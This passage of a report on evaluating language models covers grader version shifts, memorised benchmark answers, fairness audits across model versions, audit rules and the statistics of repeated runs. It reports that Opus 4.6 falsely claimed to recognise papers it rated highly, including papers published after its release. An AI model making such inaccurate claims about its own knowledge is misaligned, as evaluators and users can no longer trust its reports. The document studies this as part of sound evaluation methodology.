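A reviewer writes a critique and then turns it into a rating, and a new model version could differ from the old one in either step. To separate the two steps, Guo removed all scores and recommendations from the two Opus versions' reviews of 79 papers. Each version then rated both sets of critiques without seeing the papers. The table gives the share of critiques that received a 3 or 4.

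| | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critique written by Opus 4.6 | 28% | 49% |
| Critique written by Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

Replacing the old critiques with the new ones lowered the share by an average of 35 points (28 with one rater and 42 with the other). Opus 5.5 was the more lenient of the two raters when both judged the same critique, by an average of 14 points.

The remaining 30 points of the gap come from the original reviews. Opus 4.6 placed 65% of the papers on the accept side in its reviews, 37 points more than when it rated its own critiques. Opus 5.5 placed 14% on the accept side, only 7 points more than when it rated its own critiques. The parts add up to the whole gap of −51 points (−35 + 14 − 30).

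Opus 5.5 found more faults in the papers than Opus 4.6 did, with roughly the same accuracy. After another model had rewritten all the critiques in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. For 30 of the papers, GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against the text and judged that it supported 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6.

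For 22 of the papers, the raters were also given the paper itself, and Opus 5.5 became the stricter one by 14 points. So whether a new grader is stricter can depend on how much material it is given.

### When the new version remembers the answers

When a new model version is tested as a reviewer on papers with known decisions, it could look like a better judge because it may have memorised those decisions in training. Given only the titles of 60 decided ICLR 2026 papers, Opus 5.5 recognised 28 and correctly named the first author of 27 of them. It recognised none of 20 invented titles. Opus 4.6 recognised one of the 60 papers.

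In its reviews, Opus 4.6 wrote that it recognised 11 of 39 decided papers, and it placed all 11 on the accept side. Guo expected about five, based on the model's verdicts on similar papers that it did not claim to recognise. Three of the 11 had been rejected and one withdrawn, so accurate memory of the outcomes can't explain the result. Opus 4.6 also wrote that it recognised 19 ICLR 2027 submissions that first appeared online months after its release. It may tend to make this claim about papers it rates highly. Opus 5.5 wrote that it recognised 14 of the decided papers and accepted five of them, as expected.

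Guo excluded reviews with such claims from the version comparisons. A model cannot remember the outcome of a submission that has not been decided yet. Guo registered tests of the models' ratings against the ICLR 2027 decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026.

### Replacing a model grader

A model that reviews papers is a grader, so the same risk applies to any evaluation with a fixed pass mark. If the kitchen shop replaces its grader, every reply may receive a different mark even though the replies haven't changed.

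Switching to a new model version can change marks considerably. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had successive model versions mark the same 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes shifted the average mark by more than chance could explain, but in different directions. The average rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and then fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6, a drop that a school switching graders at that point could have mistaken for a decline in its pupils' writing.

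Comparing a grader's marks with human marks on 100 essays gives a correction for its average strictness. With a separate correction for each version, the false drop of 133 points disappeared on average, but individual essays could still be wrongly passed or failed. With a pass mark of 600, the grader Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The pass mark therefore has to be validated again for each version, and even then this grader's marks alone should not determine who passes.

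Detecting a shift takes less work than correcting it. According to Sunkavalli, if both versions mark the same 20 essays, the chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts is at least 86%. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, takes about 100 essays.

A single correction works only if the new grader is stricter or more lenient by a similar amount on all the work it grades. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared graders on research proposals and found three kinds of change. Qwen 3.6 was mostly just more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so adding a constant could not correct its scores. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it wrote specific comments about each one. Rephrasing the prompt restored part of the spread in its scores.

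When the model version changed, 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top-rated 30% were replaced by others, 12 to 35 percentage points more than in repeats with the same version. Zhang and Yang propose about 200 trial marks on items of known quality before a new grader takes over. If the new marks are only higher or lower overall, the evaluator can recalibrate. If the grader ranks the items differently, the old items need new marks. A grader that no longer distinguishes good work from bad should not be used.

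There is also evidence that a grader's accuracy can stay stable between versions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax M2 series as graders on four data sets. Accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 points from one release to the next, and none of the nine differences was statistically significant. On three of the data sets, the grader had to choose the better of two answers. A grader that becomes equally strict with both answers can still choose the same winner, so these verdicts may carry over better than marks with a fixed threshold. Verdicts on individual items can still change when overall accuracy stays similar.

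The kitchen shop can regrade saved answers when an alarm goes off, but regrading also works as a routine check. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had the current grader regrade a fixed set of human-marked answers at regular intervals. After Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 simulated runs. When a stricter grading prompt also lowered the product's apparent score, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs.

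If the kitchen shop has to replace its model and its grader at the same time, it can use the same kind of swap as Guo and have the old and new graders each mark the replies from both models.

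## How long does a result stay valid?

In its first run, the kitchen shop's model passed on 164 of 200 emails. That will always be true of that model with that prompt, those emails and that grader. But "Our assistant answers 82% of emails correctly" is a claim about the assistant customers are using now, so it can become false even if nobody made a mistake in the test.

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, distinguishes a model's age from *claim currency*, which is how well a conclusion still holds after models and the systems around them have changed. Iacono proposes that rankings, accuracy figures and claims that AI can't do something tend to go out of date quickly, while findings about people, such as how far students trust a chatbot, may last longer. Nobody has measured how quickly each kind of claim goes out of date.

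Published evaluations usually describe old models. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications that tested language models and found that the median age of the newest model in each was 474 days. Among publications from 2026 whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after the successor's release. Faster peer review would not help much, because among journal articles that appeared after the successor and had a usable submission date, 81% reached the journal when the successor was already out.

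An old result may still hold for a model's successor, but readers often can't check. In Iacono's hand-picked set of 40 studies, only seven gave a precise model identifier, and only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor.

### Three rounds of venture decisions

For *Auditing a Moving Target*, Mika Facchini repeated a fairness audit over 13 months to see whether its results would last. Language models played a venture capitalist who decides whether to invest in a start-up and how many euros to offer. In the first two rounds the start-up was always the same language-learning tool, and the third round added five others. For each start-up, only the founder's name, gender and university varied. Each name suggested one of six origins. Half the founders had studied at Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest at less prestigious universities in the same three countries. These combinations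 gave 216 founder profiles, and each model judged every profile 25 times for each start-up.

The rounds took place in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in total. By the second, Google and Mistral had retired their two models used in the first round, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek V3.1 from the service Facchini had used. Only GPT-4.1, a pinned version, was still available under its old name.

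In 2025 GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders, on an average investment of €121,000. A year later the gap was about €13,000. Facchini reports these gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By this measure, the elite premium shrank from 0.47 to 0.37, and a premium of 0.30 for French names over white American ones disappeared.

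There is fairly good evidence that GPT-4.1 changed, but weaker evidence for a change in any single effect. If each call counts as a separate observation, the decrease in the elite premium is statistically significant (p = 0.03 after correction for nine comparisons). But the calls used only 36 names, and the model's responses varied by name. When Facchini allowed for this, none of the nine changes was significant individually, though the nine together were (p = 0.005).

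The next table gives the elite premium for every run on the language-learning tool. Where a row lists several models, each replaced the one before it.

| Model | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | n/a | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, V4 Pro | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
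| Mistral Large 2411, 2512 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | n/a | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The premium was positive in all 16 runs, but its size varied from 0.17 to 0.88. Two models changed more in the last five weeks than GPT-4.1 had in a year, although their names stayed the same. Facchini repeated the evaluation of each model only once at this short interval, so it is unclear how much of the change was ordinary variation between runs.

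The size of a bias also depends on how one measures it. Mistral's *d* more than doubled between its two versions, while the gap in euros fell from about 24,000 to 20,000. The new version's offers varied much less, so the smaller gap was larger relative to their spread.

The third study used the October round, in which six models judged all six start-ups. The five new start-ups ranged from delivery software to second-hand children's clothes. The elite premium was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and start-up, and statistically significant in 33. The three results that were not significant all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

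### A shared bias and evidence about one model

Facchini argues that a whole class of models can share a bias, but that evidence of it from one model applies only to that model. Models from different companies learn from similar text, which reflects investors' past preference for famous universities. A model's successor will probably learn the same preference, but an audit of the earlier model can't show how strong that preference will be.

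The audit supports the second half of this argument better than the first. Facchini chose the elite premium as a test case partly because it was large and present in all the models, and wrote the hypotheses for the first two studies after collecting their data. The premium's persistence is therefore less surprising than 16 positive results out of 16 would suggest. The French premium disappeared, which shows that other biases can be less durable. The third study is stronger evidence because Facchini predicted the direction of the effect before running it, but it covers only one kind of decision.

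If the direction of a bias stays the same when a model is replaced, an old audit is still useful as a warning. A fund that learned in 2025 that its model favored Harvard graduates had good reason to expect the same bias in the replacement, and to hide the university from the new model or test for the bias before using it. The fund could not learn from the old audit whether the new bias was small enough to accept.

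It could also lead the fund to check the wrong measure. DeepSeek V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among the founders it funded, gave the elite ones about €30,000 more. For V4 Pro, the gap in the funding rate was 33 percentage points and the gap in the amount was about €9,000. Someone who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

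An audit that found no bias is harder to apply to later models. The absence of bias in one model is not evidence that its whole class is unbiased, and a successor could develop a bias.

### Notice periods and yearly audits

Facchini also examined 43 passages from six companies' documentation, policies and contracts to see what they promise customers about changes to models. For generally available models, OpenAI and Mistral state a notice period of six months before a shutdown, but both gave only three months for the models in the audit. Anthropic states 60 days, Together AI states two to three weeks, and Google states no notice period for stable versions. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same, although large customers may negotiate their own terms.

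These periods are all shorter than the period for which a bias audit is valid in New York City. Local Law 144 covers automated tools that screen candidates for jobs and promotions. Under the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), an employer may not use such a tool if its last audit is more than a year old. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group.

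DeepSeek's results show how much this ratio can change between versions. The law doesn't cover education, but the same calculation works for it. The overall funding rates and the gaps between the groups imply that V3.1 funded about 62% of elite founders and 56% of the others, a ratio of 0.89. V4 Pro funded about 91% and 57%, a ratio of 0.63. An employer whose tool changed this much a month after its audit could keep using the old figure for another 11 months.

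Even a new audit may partly describe an old model, because the auditor normally uses data from the tool's past decisions. One example in the rule uses three years of data. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply each year. For two years the tool selects half of each group, and then a new version selects half of the men but only 35% of the women. Over all three years the tool has selected 50% of the men and 45% of the women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90, although the ratio for the current version is 0.70.

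An employer could avoid this by using only decisions made since the last change of model. NYC DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), allows such limits but calls for an explanation. But the employer has to know when the model changed, and the summary it must publish doesn't have to name the model version. The employer is responsible for having the audit done even when a vendor supplies the tool and a third company runs the model inside it.

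Employers may feel little pressure to do even the yearly audit. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the State Comptroller found in December 2025 that the city's enforcement of the law was "ineffective".

The EU's AI Act suits changing models better because it will require companies that offer high-risk systems to monitor them for as long as they are in use. But Facchini finds no notice period in the Act for changes to a model that another company supplies, so a company may have to monitor its system without any right to be warned of such changes. The high-risk duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

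### By the calendar or after an event?

A yearly repeat is simple to plan and easy for a regulator to check, but models don't change on a yearly schedule. Facchini audited Gemini 3.7 Flash on 14 September 2026, and 24 days later Google began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Under a one-year rule, the result would have stayed valid for another 341 days, even though requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash no longer reached the audited model.

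Facchini therefore recommends a new audit whenever the model changes. This works for Google's switch, which the company announced in its changelog. But nobody announced a change to GPT-4.1 between the first two rounds, so someone waiting for an announcement would not have repeated that audit. Evaluators need to repeat audits after announced changes and also on a schedule, to catch unannounced ones.

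If changes happen at random times and every repeat run detects them, a change goes unnoticed for half the interval between runs on average. That is six months with yearly runs and about two weeks with monthly ones. The right interval depends on how much harm the system could do before a change is detected.

Some events call for only a partial repeat.

| Event | How the evaluator can find out | What to repeat |
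|---|---|---|
| A new model version, or notice that the old one will go | The provider's release notes and retirement pages | Both versions on the same items, while both are available |
| A changed default, such as reasoning effort or a safety filter | Release notes, or an alarm from a scheduled run | The same items, with the setting stated explicitly if possible |
| Edited items or notes on correct answers | The version number of the data set | Only the grading if the questions are unchanged, otherwise the whole run |
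| A new grader or new grading instructions | The evaluator's own records, or a retirement notice for the grading model | The grading of saved answers, with the old and new graders |
| Different users or different requests | A sample of recent requests | The current model on newly drawn items |

The first event has a deadline, because evaluators can compare the old and new models side by side only while the old one is still available. Three months is enough to test the kitchen shop's 200 emails but may be too short for a large audit that needs human graders. The shop can prepare by keeping its test ready to run.

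It is best to run these tests before adopting the new version. Chishti and colleagues would block an update until it reaches the pass mark for each kind of risk. If the update fails, the team changes its prompt or uses a fallback, then tests again. This only works if the customer decides when to switch, so it can't protect anyone who uses a model name that the provider redirects to new versions.

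A full repeat after every update can be expensive. Iacono suggests choosing a small set of cases in advance, such as difficult items, important failures and answers close to the pass mark, and running only those on the new model. The shop might choose 20 emails about refunds and faulty goods. These can't give a new overall score, because they are not typical of its emails, but a clear change in their results would justify a full run. Results close to the pass mark often change even when the same test is repeated on the same model, so the shop should first run these emails several times on the old model. It is still an open question whether such small sets reliably predict the result of a full run.

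### What to record for a later repeat

Anyone who repeats an evaluation needs to know what was different the first time. The original evaluator should save:

- the model name requested, the name the provider returned, and the date and time of every run
- the full prompt as the harness sent it
- all settings, including reasoning effort, token limits and anything left at its default
- the versions of the harness and the data set, the tools the model could use, and the provider or product through which it ran
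- the grader's exact version, settings and instructions
- every raw answer, including errors and replies in the wrong format

In 2025, the software used for Facchini's audit didn't save the model names that the providers returned. A year later, Facchini could use old billing records to support the identity of three of the models, but OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough to do this for GPT-4.1. The only evidence that the 2025 round used GPT-4.1 is the saved code that requested it, so nobody can now tell whether OpenAI returned the same model in both years.

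The prompts were better documented. Facchini had saved every prompt as sent, and the files from the first two rounds were byte-for-byte identical, so a change of prompt did not explain the results. A reader might otherwise have suspected one, because the project's files also contained a second version of the prompt, which limited investments to between €10,000 and €1 million.

Raw answers let researchers correct processing mistakes. In Facchini's audit, 251 replies didn't follow the required format, but every decision could be recovered from the saved text. In the third study, Claude gave faulty replies more often for founders with minority names (0.73%) than for the others (0.27%), so leaving those replies out would have skewed the measurement of bias.

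Saved answers can also outlast the models that produced them. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a self-audit of a study that named 15 models, reports that ten of them disappeared between the end of the measurements on 11 June 2026 and a check on 17 August. The researchers could still redo much of their analysis because they had kept 293 raw outputs.

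## How many repeats are enough, and of what?

An evaluator with a limited budget has to choose between more runs, more items, more graders and a second team. It is worth repeating whatever adds most to the uncertainty of the result, and the evaluator can use a few formulas to find out what that is.

### What a run buys and what an item buys

Suppose a model takes a 200-item test. It has a 90% chance of solving each of 100 items and a 50% chance of solving each of the other 100, so its expected score is 70%.

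The *prediction variance*, p(1 − p) for an item with success probability p, is 0.09 for the easy half, 0.25 for the hard half and 0.17 on average. *Data variance* measures how much the items differ in difficulty. Both probabilities are 0.2 away from the mean of 0.7, so the data variance is 0.2² = 0.04. According to the *law of total variance*, the two add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance = 0.04 + 0.17 = 0.21

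This is the variance of a single answer to a single randomly drawn item. For a score averaged over N items with K runs, the standard error is

SE = √((data variance + prediction variance / K) / N)

| Runs of the 200 items | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.7 |
| Endless | 1.4 |

Adding items reduces both parts of the variance, while adding runs reduces only the prediction variance. Five runs of 200 items take 1,000 answers and give a standard error of 1.9 points. One run of 1,000 different items takes the same number of answers and gives a standard error of 1.4 points, which is about the lowest that repeated runs of the 200 items could reach.

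Two unchanged runs use the same items, so the data variance doesn't affect the difference between their scores. That difference has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.17 / 200), or 4.1 points, so the two scores will be within about 8 points of each other 95% of the time. About a third of the individual outcomes will differ between the runs.

The kitchen shop's test is much steadier. Its test-retest disagreement of 7% implies a prediction variance of half that, 0.035. With a score of 82%, the total variance is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148, which leaves 0.113 for the data variance. The standard error is 2.7 points with one run and would be 2.4 with infinitely many, so averaging runs would improve the shop's estimate of how the model will handle future emails very little.

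*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the formula to show that further runs have little effect once the prediction variance divided by K is much smaller than the data variance. If the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, two runs remove a third of the variance compared with one run, and four remove half, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging over runs. Suppose that at temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer. In the example, it would then solve all the easy items and, if the hard items with a 50% success rate split evenly, half of those. The expected score would rise to 75%, and the prediction variance would fall to zero. But the data variance would rise from 0.04 to 0.19, giving a standard error of 3.1 points that more runs could not reduce. Miller therefore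 advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

### Two ways to get the error bar wrong

An evaluator with five runs of 200 items might treat them as 1,000 independent answers. In the example, this gives a standard error of 1.4 points. The correct figure is 1.3 for performance on these 200 items, which NIST calls *benchmark accuracy*, and 1.9 for performance on the wider population of similar questions, which it calls *generalized accuracy*. Readers need to know which of the two an error bar describes in order to interpret it.

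Some leaderboards publish error bars that reflect only the variation between repeated runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed the results of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The published intervals treated the 89 tasks as fixed, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

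Items may also not be fully independent. Some reading tests have many questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's *clustered standard error* accounts for this by including how much results within each group vary together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The shop would have the same problem if 30 of its emails came from one long argument with a customer.

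An evaluator needs at least two runs to estimate the two variances. The differences between a model's answers to the same item give the prediction variance. The spread of the item averages, after subtracting the prediction noise that remains in them, gives the data variance. This correction matters a great deal when comparing similar models. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Wang drew five answers per problem and found that omitting the correction made the estimated data variance of the difference between models wrong by about 70%.

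### Comparing two systems on the same items

Two systems that are given the same test get the same easy and hard items. In a *paired comparison*, the evaluator subtracts one system's score from the other's on each item and analyses the differences, so any difficulty that affects both systems equally cancels out.

Suppose a new prompt raises the chance of success by 3 points on every item in the example, to 93% and 53%. Because the gain is the same on every item, the data variance of the difference is zero, even though the items differ in difficulty. The only remaining variation is prediction noise, which averaging can remove. The next table shows how large an observed difference must be to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The last column gives Wang's figures for typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

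| Method | Example: 200 items, ten runs when averaged (points) | HumanEval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run of each | 8.8 | 12 |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4.7 | 8 |
| Paired, one run of each | 7.9 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 2.5 | 2 to 4 |

Neither pairing nor averaging is enough to make a 3-point gain stand out in the example, but the combination is.

Real changes help on some items and hurt on others, so the data variance of a difference is rarely zero. Wang measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, in paired comparisons, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, the standard error from the data was typically less than half the standard error from the predictions. It was about a sixth as large as the prediction error for two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point and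 tested on SWE-bench Verified. The gap between those two versions was 1.7 standard errors with pairing alone and 3.5 when Wang also averaged over five successive stages of training.

The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, though the total was about the same. All of Wang's evidence comes from tests with right and wrong answers, so it may not apply to essays or reviews marked on a scale.

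Readers of a leaderboard usually can't do a paired analysis because they don't have the results for each item. Wang offers them a rule of thumb that, with one run per model, the standard error of a paired difference is roughly √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the score and N is the number of items. For two models near 70% on 500 items, that is about 2 points, so a lead of less than 4 points could easily be chance.

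### From a difference to a number of runs

An evaluator can also work backwards from the smallest difference worth detecting, which Miller calls δ. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the 5% significance level, a paired comparison needs

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + P_A/K + P_B/K) / δ²

items. P_A and P_B are the prediction variances of the two systems, and ω² is the data variance of the difference between them.

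For the prompt that adds 3 points, ω² is zero and the two prediction variances are 0.170 and 0.157. The evaluator would need about 2,850 items with one run of each prompt, or 15 runs of each prompt with only 200 items.

Miller's example has no prediction noise and an ω² of 1/9, and needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference. Miller therefore advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions. Miller says that 1/9 follows from a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, but the paper's formula gives 1/12 for that correlation, and about 730 questions. A minimum of 1,000 is still a reasonable order of magnitude. Miller calculates that with 198 questions and realistic prediction noise, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

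If only the existing items matter, each system needs about 16 × (standard deviation between runs / difference)² runs. Bjarnason and colleagues apply essentially this formula to coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, where the median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

| True gain (points) | Runs per agent, steadiest agent (SD 0.7) | Median agent (SD 1.5) | Noisiest agent (SD 1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
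| 1 | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To detect a 1-point gain with a median agent, a team has to run each of the two agents 36 times on 500 tasks, or 36,000 attempts in total. Even then, the team will know only which agent is better on those 500 tasks.

A test with a single task can require even more runs. In the flight-delay study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that detecting the gain from the larger model would take about 21 runs of each model, and that separating the best and worst harnesses on the same model would take 39 to 113 runs of each harness. They calculated these numbers from gaps they had already observed, and the largest gap in a set of noisy results tends to overstate the true difference. It is safer to choose, before running anything, the smallest difference that would change the decision, and to base the number of runs on that.

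A standard deviation measured between runs is also safer to use than one calculated from p(1 − p), because runs sometimes vary more than independent answers would. With enough runs, even a gain of a tenth of a point becomes statistically significant, so the kitchen shop still has to decide whether such a gain justifies a longer prompt.

### Why repeats may sharpen a ranking more than a score

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the most that repetition can achieve on one test. They had 16 models solve 99 recent programming problems from the site LeetCode five times with each of two prompts. For each model they calculated a ceiling,

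1 + prediction variance / data variance,

which is the largest factor by which repeats can reduce the variance of a score. The median was 1.34. Endless repeats would therefore narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% for the model that benefited most. The kitchen shop's ceiling is similar, at 1.31, but the ceiling for the 200-item example is 5.25, and endless runs would narrow that interval by 56%.

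The LeetCode ceiling is low because the models were consistent. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems. The study mostly used a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature or more problems of moderate difficulty would probably raise the ceiling.

Zhou and colleagues' ceiling is compatible with Wang's finding that averaging helps a lot. The ceiling applies to a single model's score, where the difficulty of the items contributes fully to the uncertainty, whereas Wang's finding is about differences between models, where pairing has already removed much of that uncertainty. Even with five runs each and a paired analysis, though, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the LeetCode leaderboard were too close to separate.

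In a third study, *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) looked at rankings. They gave eight models 105 maths problems in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They ran each of these four conditions three times at a temperature of 0.7, which gave 12 single-run rankings. Ten of the 12 had at least one pair of models in a different order from the three runs combined. Averaging three runs reduced the standard error by only about 5%, but using two runs removed about 83% of the reversals. They recommend two runs as an affordable default.

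That recommendation is weaker than the 83% suggests. The reference ranking came from the same three runs, so any two of them make up most of it, and a fourth run might have changed the reference itself. Eight models form 28 pairs, and a single reversal between two nearly equal models was enough to count a ranking as unstable. The number of runs never changed which models differed significantly from the leader, Grok-4. Two runs are a sensible minimum for a published ranking, but they don't show that models ranked next to each other really differ.

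Zhou and colleagues also work out how to divide a budget when new items are expensive. If an item costs c times as much as one model answer, the best number of runs is

√(c × prediction variance / data variance).

If writing and checking a note for one email costs the shop as much as 50 replies, four runs are best. If a note costs as much as five replies, one run is best. The best number of runs is not very sensitive to c, so a rough estimate of the cost is enough. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to run their benchmark two or three times is to measure the two variances, which show whether more runs are worthwhile.

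To help find faulty items, *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2026) scores each prompt's difficulty from the share of repeated attempts that give a correct answer.

### Errors that every run repeats

All of these formulas assume the errors are random. If an error is systematic, more runs can make the evaluator more confident in a wrong score. Suppose the harness in the 200-item example has a parsing bug that loses one correct answer in 20, so the expected score falls from 70% to 66.5%. After one run, the 95% interval will typically go from about 60% to 73%, which includes the true value of 70%. With unlimited runs, it would narrow to about 64% to 69% and exclude the true value.

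Rerunning the same harness, however many times, therefore doesn't remove the error caused by a bug like Singapore's in the joint test of Llama 3.1, a biased grader or a leaked data set. Messing found this effect in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Messing defined the correct value as the average over three model graders and five prompts. Intervals based on a single grader and prompt should have contained that value 95% of the time, but with 2,000 matches they did so only 78% of the time. More matches narrowed the intervals but didn't move their centres to the correct value.

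Varying the prompt can expose a fault that reruns miss. Messing tried five wordings on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. One wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Across the other four wordings, the choice of prompt explained 2.7% of the variance in the score. Including the faulty wording and marking its cut-off replies as wrong would have raised that share to 70%. Rerunning only the faulty wording would have produced a consistently low score and given no reason to suspect the prompt.

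Some biases remain even when an evaluator varies almost everything. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) describes a simulation in which three model graders marked 120 short texts by learners of English, using four wordings of the instructions. The model graders were given a stronger preference for long answers than the simulated human graders. Their average marks still had excellent reliability and agreed with the human marks at least as well as the humans agreed with each other. Only a direct check of whether marks rose with length revealed the bias.

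### A small crossed design

An evaluator who doesn't know where the uncertainty comes from can vary several things at once in every combination, which is called a *crossed design*. The kitchen shop could have two teams each build a harness and run it three times on each of two sets of 200 emails. That makes 12 runs and 2,400 replies. Two graders then each mark every reply, which gives 24 scores. The following invented results are averages over the three runs.

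| | Old emails, grader 1 | Old emails, grader 2 | New emails, grader 1 | New emails, grader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 82 | 78 | 77 | 73 |
| Team B | 81 | 77 | 70 | 66 |

Grader 2 is 4 points stricter everywhere, which a constant correction would fix. The teams are 1 point apart on the old emails, which could be noise if single runs have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, but 7 points apart on the new ones. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. It suggests that team B's harness handles something in the new emails badly, perhaps their length. The shop should read team B's transcripts for the new emails before paying for more runs.

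*Generalisability theory*, which psychologists developed in the 1970s for tests with human raters, turns such a table into variances after removing the part of each difference that interactions and noise would produce anyway. For example, the variance between the two teams' averages is 4²/2 = 8. Subtracting half of the interaction's mean square of 9 leaves 3.5 for the teams themselves.

| Source | Estimated variance (squared points) | Share |
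|---|---|---|
| Data set | 27.5 | 56% |
| Team and data set together (interaction) | 8.4 | 17% |
| Grader | 8.0 | 16% |
| Team | 3.5 | 7% |
| Repeated run | 1.7 | 3% |

The evaluator can then predict the error of a future design by dividing each variance by the number of levels the design would average over. Using three runs instead of one would reduce the 1.7 to about 0.6 and leave everything else unchanged. Using two graders would reduce the 8.0 to 4.0.

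Two teams or two graders are far too few for precise estimates. Even with three models and four prompts in Kishore's simulation, the 95% interval for the variance between models ran from 0.02 to 4.1. A small crossed design can reveal a large problem and show where to look, but the percentages it gives are rough.

Kishore's simulation also shows that repeated runs of one setup can overstate reliability, which it measures as the share of the variance in the marks that reflects real differences between the texts. A single grader with one prompt had a reliability of about 0.93 when judged only by its own repeats, but 0.74 when disagreement with other acceptable models and prompts counted as error. Five runs of that setup raised the second figure to only 0.78, while a single run of each of three models raised it to 0.87. Four marks from two models with two prompts each raised it to 0.88. These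 figures depend on the variances that Kishore chose, so they illustrate the method and are not evidence about real graders.

Messing applied the same approach to real graders. On 141 answers from the safety benchmark AILuminate, the choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between graders about particular answers added 16.7%. Repeated runs contributed less than 0.5%. Using three graders with three prompts each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single setup. Using five prompts, three graders and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as a single setup and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

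MMLU has an answer key, so it needs no grader, and its items accounted for about 80% of the variance. Running each item three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as dividing the same budget between items and prompt wordings. So the kitchen shop, which uses a model grader, should try a second grader early, while a team with an answer key should look for more items first.

Averaging over graders can also make individual verdicts more accurate. On Chatbot Arena, the combined marks of three graders, each given five prompts, agreed with the human voter in 72.5% of matches, compared with 67.0% for a single grader. The gain was only 1.3 points when the graders compared the two answers directly instead of marking each on a scale.

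### More items or more human graders?

Human marks are expensive, so an evaluator who can afford 1,000 of them has to choose between collecting five people's marks on each of 200 items and one person's mark on each of 1,000. The formula for runs applies here too, with the graders' disagreement in place of prediction variance. If the goal is only to estimate the average score, and the graders' errors are independent, marking 1,000 items once is always at least as precise as marking 200 items five times.

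*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) confirms this for rankings. With a fixed budget, system rankings were more consistent when studies collected one rating per document than when they collected two ratings per document for half as many documents.

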